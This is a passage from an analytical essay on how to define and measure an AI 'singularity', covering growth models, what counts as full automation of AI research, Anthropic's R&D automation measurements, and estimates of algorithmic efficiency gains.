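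A low floor on generation time can still allow an enormous acceleration. Suppose every generation doubles the level of AI, A, the first takes 12 months, and each takes 10% less time than the last. Without a floor, A would become infinite at month 120. If no generation can take less than one month, the acceleration ends around month 110, after 24 successively shorter doublings have increased A roughly 17-million-fold. A then doubles once a month, reaching 33 doublings in total by month 120.

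Ord considers the following trajectory quite plausible. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. Doubling times then fall as AI takes over more of the work and the loop speeds up, until growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, growth flattens as AI runs out of room to improve. If a singularity is defined by shortening doubling times, whether this trajectory includes one could depend on when automation becomes "full". If the loop is already close to its minimum length by then, doubling times might stay constant afterwards, and the definition would not be met even though most of the acceleration had just happened.

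The final plateau could be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. AI could stall because silicon chips or neural networks have reached their limits, or because the available training data contains too little about some subjects. Ord doesn't find this very reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of AI research into each year.

### Economists' two kinds of explosion

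Economists have found the same ambiguity in the word "singularity". In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones define two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They suggest that Kurzweil's 2045 is the date of a Type I event, while Vinge appears to predict a Type II. Their reading of Vinge is debatable, since he wrote of a point past which our models stop working. The distinction is still useful because a Type II singularity happens at a particular moment, while a date for a Type I singularity can only mark the start of a new pattern of growth.

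Type I growth can occur when machines do all the work of producing goods and technology improves at its usual pace. For a given level of technology, output is then proportional to the stock of machines, so the economy can grow as fast as it can build more of them. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year and investment initially makes the stock of machines grow by 10% a year, ignoring wear and tear. Output then grows by about 12% a year. After 35 years the level of technology has doubled, so investing the same share of output makes the stock of machines grow by 20% a year, and output grows by 22%. After another 35 years output grows by 42% a year. The economy's doubling time has fallen from nearly six years to well under two. It will keep falling towards zero, but output will remain finite at every date.

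If machines also do all the research, Aghion and colleagues find that Type II growth can follow, as long as existing knowledge makes further discoveries easier. More machines produce more ideas, which raise output, which pays for still more machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that output can become infinite in finite time even before machines can do everything. Their condition is

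Γ ÷ [(1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)] > 1

where Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, Φ is the share of production tasks they can do, and θ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. When θ is zero, past discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder. If machines can do half of production, they then need to do just over half of research. When θ is −1, ideas get much harder to find, and with half of production automated even complete automation of research would not be enough. With 80% of production automated, however, 40% of research is the threshold.

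This result is more fragile than the formula suggests. It assumes that enough automated work can compensate for a shortage of human work. If tasks instead complement each other strongly, Aghion and colleagues find that the scarce human tasks prevent an explosion until machines can do all of them. Korinek and Suh also expect resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, to constrain growth eventually. Ord's objection to continuous equations also applies, because new machines in the model contribute to research as soon as anyone invests in them, while a real factory takes time to build. If that delay has a minimum, output may grow super-exponentially but cannot become infinite.

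*Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek, lists another possibility that people easily mistake for a growth explosion. AI might raise the growth rate to a permanently higher level, as the Industrial Revolution raised global growth from near zero to a little over 2% a year. Doubling times would shorten during the transition and then stay constant, much as they do in Ord's trajectory once the generation time reaches its floor.

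### Would the acceleration last?

If a singularity isn't a literal infinity, a forecaster who expects one has to say how far the acceleration would go. The philosopher David Thorstad centres his criticism on this question. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he takes the hypothesis to be that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Two authors he cites set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, or about seven to ten doublings.

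He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. To show how strong the assumption of such growth can be, he cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

He uses world population to show that extrapolating even a real acceleration can be a mistake. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and growth had accelerated for so long that a famous model published in 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

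Thorstad thinks claims of sustained acceleration need unusually strong evidence, and he gives four more specific reasons for doubt. First, good ideas get harder to find. The research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Second, physical limits get closer. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Third, a single component that doesn't improve can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest don't change, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. Fourth, he argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

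The argument about chess is weaker than it looks. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but as Ord points out, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, based on the odds of winning. By that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. This dependence on the choice of measure is also a problem for claims that progress is accelerating. If A grows as a double exponential, its doubling times shrink, but the doubling times of log A are constant. An asymptote is more robust to this change of measure, since log A becomes infinite at the same time as A.

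Even an asymptote can be an artefact of measurement. If an AI system stops making mistakes, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%.

The fact that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't settle much by itself either, because r already includes this effect and can still be above 1. The researcher Jaime Sevilla made a similar objection in a forum discussion of Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper. He argued that once AI can do most useful work and output can be used to fund more AI, standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns. He added that even with weaker assumptions, growth could be ten times as fast as in today's leading economies.

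Thorstad replied that he had offered diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt and had never called them decisive. He also objected that Sevilla was confusing accelerating growth with accelerated growth. An economy that jumps from 2% growth to 20% and stays there has accelerated, but its growth is no longer accelerating. The same is true of the sudden speed-up that Forethought expects at full automation.

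Thorstad's best argument is a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers cited Alan Turing, whose talents led to the computer, to defend the idea that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines. Thorstad replies that one episode from the field's easy early days can't show that the same returns would persist through many rounds of self-improvement.

Ord concludes more generally that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an asymptote unless we assume a particular equation, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity. For example, if AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that, and the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but have no asymptote. Sceptics cannot rule out an asymptote from a period of disappointing returns either, because much better returns could follow.

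*Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote, answers this criticism by using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model to support the strong growth that Thorstad doubts. It also argues that the weak version of its hypothesis has much better arguments for it, faces less compelling objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* responds similarly to the philosophers' criticism, arguing that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety quickly.

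This is a persuasive reply about danger, and it fits Ord's warning about a constant tenfold speed-up. It is less helpful to a forecaster who defines the singularity by shortening doubling times, since progress can be fast while doubling times stay constant or even lengthen. Kendiukhov's labels add to the confusion, because he uses "weak singularity" for machines surpassing human intelligence and "strong singularity" for their intelligence becoming infinite in finite time. In his simplest illustration the two are only about two years apart, but under his logarithmic equation the strong one never happens.

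A forecaster who uses the doubling-time definition therefore has to choose how many successively shorter doublings to require, and over what range of improvement. The range should cover several generations of AI, because a single generation can contain many doublings that an observer could not time separately. In the six-month example above, the last generation alone accounts for more than ten doublings, but an observer would see only one new system.

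Whether a forecast includes a singularity can depend on how many successively shorter doublings the definition requires. With Forethought's median r, software progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the available improvement, or about three to nine doublings out of roughly 20 to 53. That is probably enough for a definition that requires three shorter doublings in a row, but it is too few for one that requires ten, which would be a thousandfold improvement.

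## When does automation count as "full"?

The doubling-time definition starts counting successively shorter doublings at "full automation". Forecasters apply this phrase to different sets of tasks: all the work people do, all of their cognitive work, or only the research and engineering that improve AI (AI R&D). They also differ on whether AI must be doing the tasks or only be able to do them. Two people with the same expectations about AI can therefore give dates for full automation that are decades apart.

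### Which tasks?

For Davidson, full automation covers only cognitive work, but in a broad sense. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes a plumber examining a leak, choosing a repair and deciding from second to second what to do next, but not the physical movement. AI that had automated every cognitive task could presumably control a robot plumber, if a suitable robot existed.

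Forethought uses a much smaller set of tasks, those done by researchers at an AI company. This set matters most for a software-only singularity, because automating other work, such as accountancy, doesn't directly improve algorithms. AI might master this research years before it could fix a plumbing leak. A forecaster who waits until all cognitive work is automated may start counting after the fastest doublings are over.

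Even the boundaries of AI R&D are unclear. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its tasks are very broad. One task for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty narrower tasks, from monitoring training runs to maintaining large computer clusters. Epoch split a task whenever AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

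A finer list may still leave out some of the work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that large research projects contain a lot of "dark matter", work that doesn't fit neatly into any category. If so, AI could pass every item on the list and still be unable to run a project.

### Counting tasks by what they earned in 2020

To say that AI can do 20% or 99% of tasks, a forecaster has to decide how much each task counts. Davidson weights them by money:

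weight of a task = what people earned in 2020 while doing it ÷ everything people earned in 2020

Someone who earned $50 an hour and spent 400 hours of the year answering customers' emails adds $20,000 to the numerator for that task. Davidson applies the weights to the smallest subtasks to avoid dealing with tasks that AI can only partly do.

Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do "~all" cognitive tasks. The weight given to each task makes no difference at exactly 100%, but it matters a great deal just below that. Suppose tasks specific to AI research accounted for one of every 2,000 dollars people earned in 2020. AI could then do 99.9% of cognitive work by this measure without doing any AI research. It could also do all of AI research but no other cognitive work, and score 0.05%.

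Another drawback of fixed weights is that work that hardly existed in 2020, such as supervising a large team of AI agents, counts for little or nothing. If AI could do everything on the 2020 list but still needed people to supervise it, automation would be full by Davidson's measure, even though the supervisors could be the main limit on the speed of research. But if the forecaster keeps adding new tasks, automation may never become full, because people whose old work disappears tend to find other useful work.

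Some tasks may also disappear without AI ever learning to do them. Epoch's example is writing a memo to summarize key findings, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate in other ways. Future systems might also improve AI in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of human tasks wouldn't measure the progress that mattered.

### Able to, or actually doing it?

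Davidson says that AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations could profitably do the engineering and reorganise their work so that AI can take over the task, and could finish those changes within a year if they made it a priority. An AI that could do a hospital's paperwork only after a five-year overhaul of its records would not meet this definition. Davidson mostly ignores the cost of running the AI, because he estimated that enough chips to match a human brain would rent for about $10 an hour.

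AI can "readily automate" a task only if it can readily perform the task and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If AI can readily perform half of all cognitive tasks but the available chips can run only one copy, it can't readily automate that half. In Davidson's example, people write a billion emails a day, so AI has to write more than a billion equally useful ones a day to replace them all.

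This bar rises as automation proceeds. If people who used to write emails become programmers, AI needs more copies to replace all the programmers. In the extreme case where AI has taken over 99% of the work and everyone has moved to the last 1%, that work has a hundred times its original workforce, and AI has to outproduce all of them.

Both of Davidson's terms describe what AI could do, but the doubling time of effective compute depends on the work it actually does. Suppose a company's AI becomes able to do all of its research in 2030, but the company requires human approval for every large experiment until 2032. By Davidson's definitions, automation is full in 2030. A forecaster who looked for shorter doubling times in 2031 might find none and wrongly conclude that full automation doesn't speed up progress.

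Forethought assumes that the company is already using the AI and never pauses to let people understand what is happening, check that the AI is safe or assess the legal risks. This simplifies the model, but a real company might require some human approval indefinitely. Its research would then never become fully automated in Forethought's sense, however capable its AI was.

### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

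Forethought also found the phrase "full automation of AI R&D" too vague about quantity, because a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million far better ones. It settled on 30 AIs for each researcher, each as capable as the person it replaces and thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour.

The choice largely determines the size of the initial jump in speed. If the company fully automated its research by replacing each researcher with two AIs of equal ability and speed, Forethought's median figures imply that software progress would be only 23% faster. Full automation with 900 times the labour would make progress nearly eight times as fast, and with a million times the labour, about 60 times as fast.

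Even when the amount of labour is fixed, researchers disagree about its effects. Five AI researchers who considered the 900-fold case guessed that it would make overall AI progress between two and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of five. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean rose to 14. The speed-up also depends on the AI's ability. AI 2027's analysis gives a 417-fold speed-up for a "superhuman AI researcher" that would be as numerous and fast as Forethought's AI but as good as the best human researcher.

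### The last few percent

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s, shows why it matters so much whether automation is full or nearly full. It gives the lower end of Davidson's range for the gain from partial automation. If AI does a share f of the work instantly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

The work gets done ten times as fast if AI does 90% of it, 100 times as fast at 99%, and 1,000 times as fast at 99.9%. Calling all three levels "full automation" obscures a hundredfold difference in speed.

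This form of the law assumes that AI works instantly. If AI is only s times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s). The table compares instant AI with AI that works 900 or 30 times as fast as people. The figure of 900 assumes that the work of Forethought's 30 copies adds up perfectly.

| Share of work AI does | Instant AI | 900 times as fast | 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
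| 99% | 100 | 90 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 474 | 29 |
| 100% | no limit | 900 | 30 |

Automating the last 1% of the work makes the overall speed-up ten times as large if AI is 900 times as fast as people, but only raises it from 23 to 30 times if AI is 30 times as fast. So the more AI outpaces people, the more it matters whether people still have to do a few of the tasks.

These are speed-ups in labour, and progress also depends on chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed among its staff, or roughly a 40-fold labour speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a speed-up of about five-fold would be enough. If AI did its share of the work instantly, a 40-fold speed-up would mean automating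 97.5% of the work, and a five-fold speed-up would mean automating 80%.

### Approaching 100%, or passing it

Whether AI ever reaches 100% can depend on a modelling choice. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, assumes that it never does. (METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems.) Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027, cutting its 33 parameters to eight. His central equation is

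rate of software improvement = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power, S is the efficiency of software and f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. Dividing L by 1 − f applies Amdahl's law, since the same number of people share fewer tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

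The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows. The curve is easier to read as a ratio of automated to unautomated work:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of AI R&D, and v sets how quickly further growth in effective compute automates the rest. With v = ½, within the range Kwa considers plausible, the ratio of automated to unautomated work is the square root of the growth since the halfway point. A hundredfold increase in effective compute makes the ratio 10 to 1, or about 91% automation. A 10,000-fold increase gives 99%, and a millionfold increase gives 99.9%. Some human work always remains, but the speed-up from automation can grow without limit.

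Kwa thinks this shape is reasonable because, once AI does more than half the work, each step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times as high in most of his simulations. The inputs are mostly educated guesses, and he built the model and wrote it up in about 15 hours, so the dates deserve less weight than the model's structure.

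Taken literally, the doubling-time definition means no singularity can begin in this model, because automation never becomes full. Lowering the threshold to 99% would give a starting date, but there would probably still be no singularity, because software in Kwa's simulations grows very fast but more slowly than an exponential, so its doubling times lengthen. He chose several assumptions to be conservative, and as a result growth can't be super-exponential unless the supply of labour or chips is too.

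The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding but has it level off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at a definite level of capability, and from then on AI does all the coding. Kwa calls the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary", but it can determine whether the same AI counts as having fully automated coding. At the capability level where this curve reaches 100%, an otherwise identical curve that levels off at 100% has reached only 95.2%. People would then still do about a twentieth of the coding, so even if AI did its share instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 21-fold.

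The curves differ most in a range that nobody has observed, so it would be hard to choose between them from evidence. The case for passing 100% is that a company has a finite number of tasks, so AI could eventually do all of them. Kwa's curve fits better if research keeps producing rare, unfamiliar problems and a small share of them always needs a person.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Experts' answers also depend on the wording. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others concerned "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases AI Impacts asked about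 feasibility, not adoption.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour only by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037, respectively.

Technology can't be the main reason for a 69-year gap between two such similar conditions. Perhaps "every task" made respondents think of an impressive machine, while "every occupation" made them think of surgeons, carpenters and nursery teachers. "Automation of labour" also suggests people actually losing their jobs, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. A forecaster who uses experts' date for full automation should therefore check which question they answered.

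### How much of its own research does AI do?

Today's AI R&D is easier to examine, though neither wording covered it. Epoch rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result.

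Anthropic adopted the scale for its R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured was at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would have to identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. The automated share of Anthropic's AI R&D in August was therefore over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on which level counts as automated.

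None of these figures is the f in Amdahl's law. If the 26% took no human time and nothing else had changed, research labour would be 1.35 times as productive. The actual gain could be smaller or larger, because people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, but Claude also saves them time on much of the rest.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings. A model that consistently overrated its own contribution would inflate every figure. A constant bias would distort the trend from February to August less, but that trend also depends on how well July's tasks represent February's work. Anthropic plans to let outside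 evaluators monitor the index.

Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and reviewing that code has become the constraint. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The share of code AI writes is a poor guide to the share of work it does, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. For this reason, a Redwood Research post offers the guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

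A reader made a similar point about a post by Kwa on the growth in Anthropic's code output. If researchers originally spent half their time on necessary work other than coding, then even free and instant coding can at most double the output of useful code. A larger increase in code output would mean that some of the code was adding little. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, which would show more directly where people are still necessary.

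The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI-assisted work rather than fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized a further conclusion, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

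The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Taken at face value, that would mean AI had automated about 92% of their work. METR treated the estimate as very weak evidence because it came from informal polls that people answered with little effort, and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

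Tests outside the leading companies also suggest that full automation is some way off. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The models included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Epoch studies AI and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks differ from Anthropic's, but it had less reason to overstate what the models could do. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, but people might still do many of the research tasks alongside it.

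Progress can speed up well before any of these measures reaches 100%. Anthropic once argued that the risk from automated research was very low because its Opus 4.6 model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) objected that it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. By October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Under a definition that starts at full automation, none of this speed-up counts towards a singularity.

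## Can effective compute be measured, and what does a doubling buy?

A forecaster who has settled when automation became full still has to time the doublings of effective compute that follow, but nobody can observe effective compute directly. The physical part is fairly simple to estimate where companies disclose their training runs. For the algorithmic part, researchers usually compare how much computation older and newer methods need for the same result, as Hernandez and Brown did for image recognition.

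Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.1 to 300 times once their error bars are included, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Anson Ho, who wrote the article and led two of the main studies, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### From 3 times a year to 60

Later work usually starts from the estimate for 2012 to 2023 by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results on how well language models predicted standard collections of text, and fitted an equation in which errors shrink as a model has more parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training) and more training text. The equation represents better algorithms as a steady yearly increase in the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text. Because training computation is roughly proportional to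 parameters times text, the two growth rates add up to the growth in efficiency. By their median estimate, the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three.

The equation treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms on any given date. Ho calls this "clearly false" in the Epoch AI post. He adds that another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

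Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, drew on a wider set of tests. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. To separate better algorithms from more computation, they used the equation

ability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share a training recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

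The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold annual gain and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one, and Ho and his co-authors could not explain the difference. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates progress without such an equation. He chose a series of thresholds on an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he found the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through these records. On the median line, the training computation required fell by a factor of 16 a year between 2023 and 2025. An average weighted by his judgement gave a factor of about 60.

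The individual lines ranged from 2 to nearly 30,000 times a year, or doubling times of 11 months to about 25 days. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable. He also suspected that a couple of inefficiently trained models, such as xAI's Grok 3, were causing the high figures. He withdrew that objection after Scher removed them and still got a median of 16, although the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44. Their forecasts for a single threshold a year ahead were fairly close, with Scher expecting the computation needed to fall 20-fold and Shah about 13-fold.

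Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to repeat a leading model's achievement falls. Followers have an advantage because they know the result is possible, may know roughly how to get it, and can train on text the leading model generated. The catch-up rate is useful for predicting how soon groups with small budgets will have a given ability, but the doubling-time definition concerns the leading systems, whose developers have no one to copy.

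### Better algorithms or better data?

Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would mean a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He finds this hard to believe, because their algorithms don't look that different. One explanation is that much of the gain came from better training data.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tried to separate the gains from newer text from the gains from newer training recipes. They trained small models on different combinations of published recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest of both improved efficiency about 15-fold in total, or 1.57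 times a year, well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give.

The experiment probably understates progress at the leading companies because it used small models and fairly easy benchmarks, and left out text written by AI. But it suggests that "algorithmic" poorly describes much of the improvement. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge similarly objects to the term because forecasters apply it to whatever improvement remains after accounting for computation.

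The source of the gains affects what might happen after full automation. Most of the text collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from more careful selection are limited. But the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that many past data improvements were of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

Data also influences which abilities improve. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) contrasts Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths and code, with Meta's older Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 can probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people need that ability, but a comparison based on it would show efficiency falling.

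Another way to improve a small model is distillation, which means training it on the output of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training computation. This is a gain of more than 30-fold only if we don't count the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation also doesn't help a company build a model better than the best existing teacher, so it can raise measured efficiency without improving the best models.

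Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, is harder to account for. Companies publish little about how much computation they spend on it, so most estimates count only the earlier training on text. Any benefit from the uncounted computation then looks like greater efficiency. Scher thought the omission was unimportant for most of the models he studied, but Grok 4 was an exception.

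### Cheaper to train, dearer to run

Models trained to reason at length before answering can also perform better with less training computation, but each answer takes more computation. Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training computation, but it cost more to use because its answers were much longer.

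Combining estimates of training efficiency with estimates of running efficiency is therefore misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three sources that put the halving time at 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Two of them concern the computation needed to train a model and the third concerns the computation needed to run it, so their agreement is weak evidence for any of the figures.

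A software-only singularity depends heavily on how efficiently AI models run. If a new method halves the compute needed for training but triples the compute needed to run each AI researcher, effective compute for training doubles, but the same chips can run only a third as many researchers. Research could still speed up if the new researchers were much more capable, but we could not infer that from the doubling in training efficiency.

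### Gains that appear only at scale

The estimates also assume that an improvement raises efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it largely replaced. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Most of the other changes they tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale.

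Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, the estimated total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of text.

If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, growth in computation can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Suppose a new design's efficiency advantage over an old one doubles whenever training runs become ten times larger. A company adopts the new design and then increases its training computation tenfold every year. Its algorithmic efficiency, measured against the old design, doubles each year without any new ideas, until its training computation stops growing.

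The choice of baseline can change the doubling time. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern variant of the Transformer. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer is always twofold, so its growth rate is zero. Doubling times are the same for every baseline only if each improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale.

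These results depend on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the computation used to train the largest models in the experiments, which had 29 million parameters and are tiny by current standards. In the Epoch AI post, Ho also notes that AI had recently kept improving without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Ho gives two reasons to revise r, the returns parameter, in opposite directions. If software improves tenfold a year, estimates of r based on threefold progress are several times too low. But if larger training runs produced much of the improvement, researchers' work accounts for less of it, and r should be lower. He concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he had thought, though still possible. He writes that no existing model accounts for gains from larger training runs, but Forethought's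 correction for hardware scale has a similar purpose.

Scale may matter for making discoveries as well as for benefiting from them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances that found researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate the most important ones. If that is still true after full automation, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might struggle to recognise the next Transformer even if they thought of it.

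### When the old algorithms could never have done it

Hernandez and Brown could measure progress in image recognition because they chose a result from 2012 and measured how little computation later methods needed to match it. At the frontier, a forecaster has to estimate the reverse, which is how much computation old algorithms would have needed to match today's result. In his Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson imagines giving experts in 2020 an enormous amount of computation and two to five years to learn how to use it. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers train small models with old methods and extrapolate.

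The extrapolation has no answer if the old methods could never have reached the result with any amount of computation. Suppose an old method approaches a score of 80% but never reaches it, and each tenfold increase in computation halves the remaining distance. New models score 70% today and improve by one percentage point a month. After five months they reach 75%, which the old method could have matched with ten times the computation it needs for 70%. Matching the new models takes another tenfold increase two and a half months later, when they reach 77.5%, and another a month and a quarter after that.

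Effective compute in this example becomes infinite at month 10, when the new models reach 80%. Its doubling times shrink exactly as the definition of the singularity requires, even though the score rises at a constant pace. The acceleration comes entirely from measuring the new models against a method whose score levels off at 80%.

Davidson avoids this problem by assuming that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. Patel and Han give a reason to doubt this assumption. They think research on model design contributed mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable at all. Without that research, very large training runs could become unstable, run out of memory or take too long to finish.

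### Looking for a four-day change

The table converts the main estimates into doubling times for algorithmic efficiency.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small models extrapolated to large ones, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 7.6 months |
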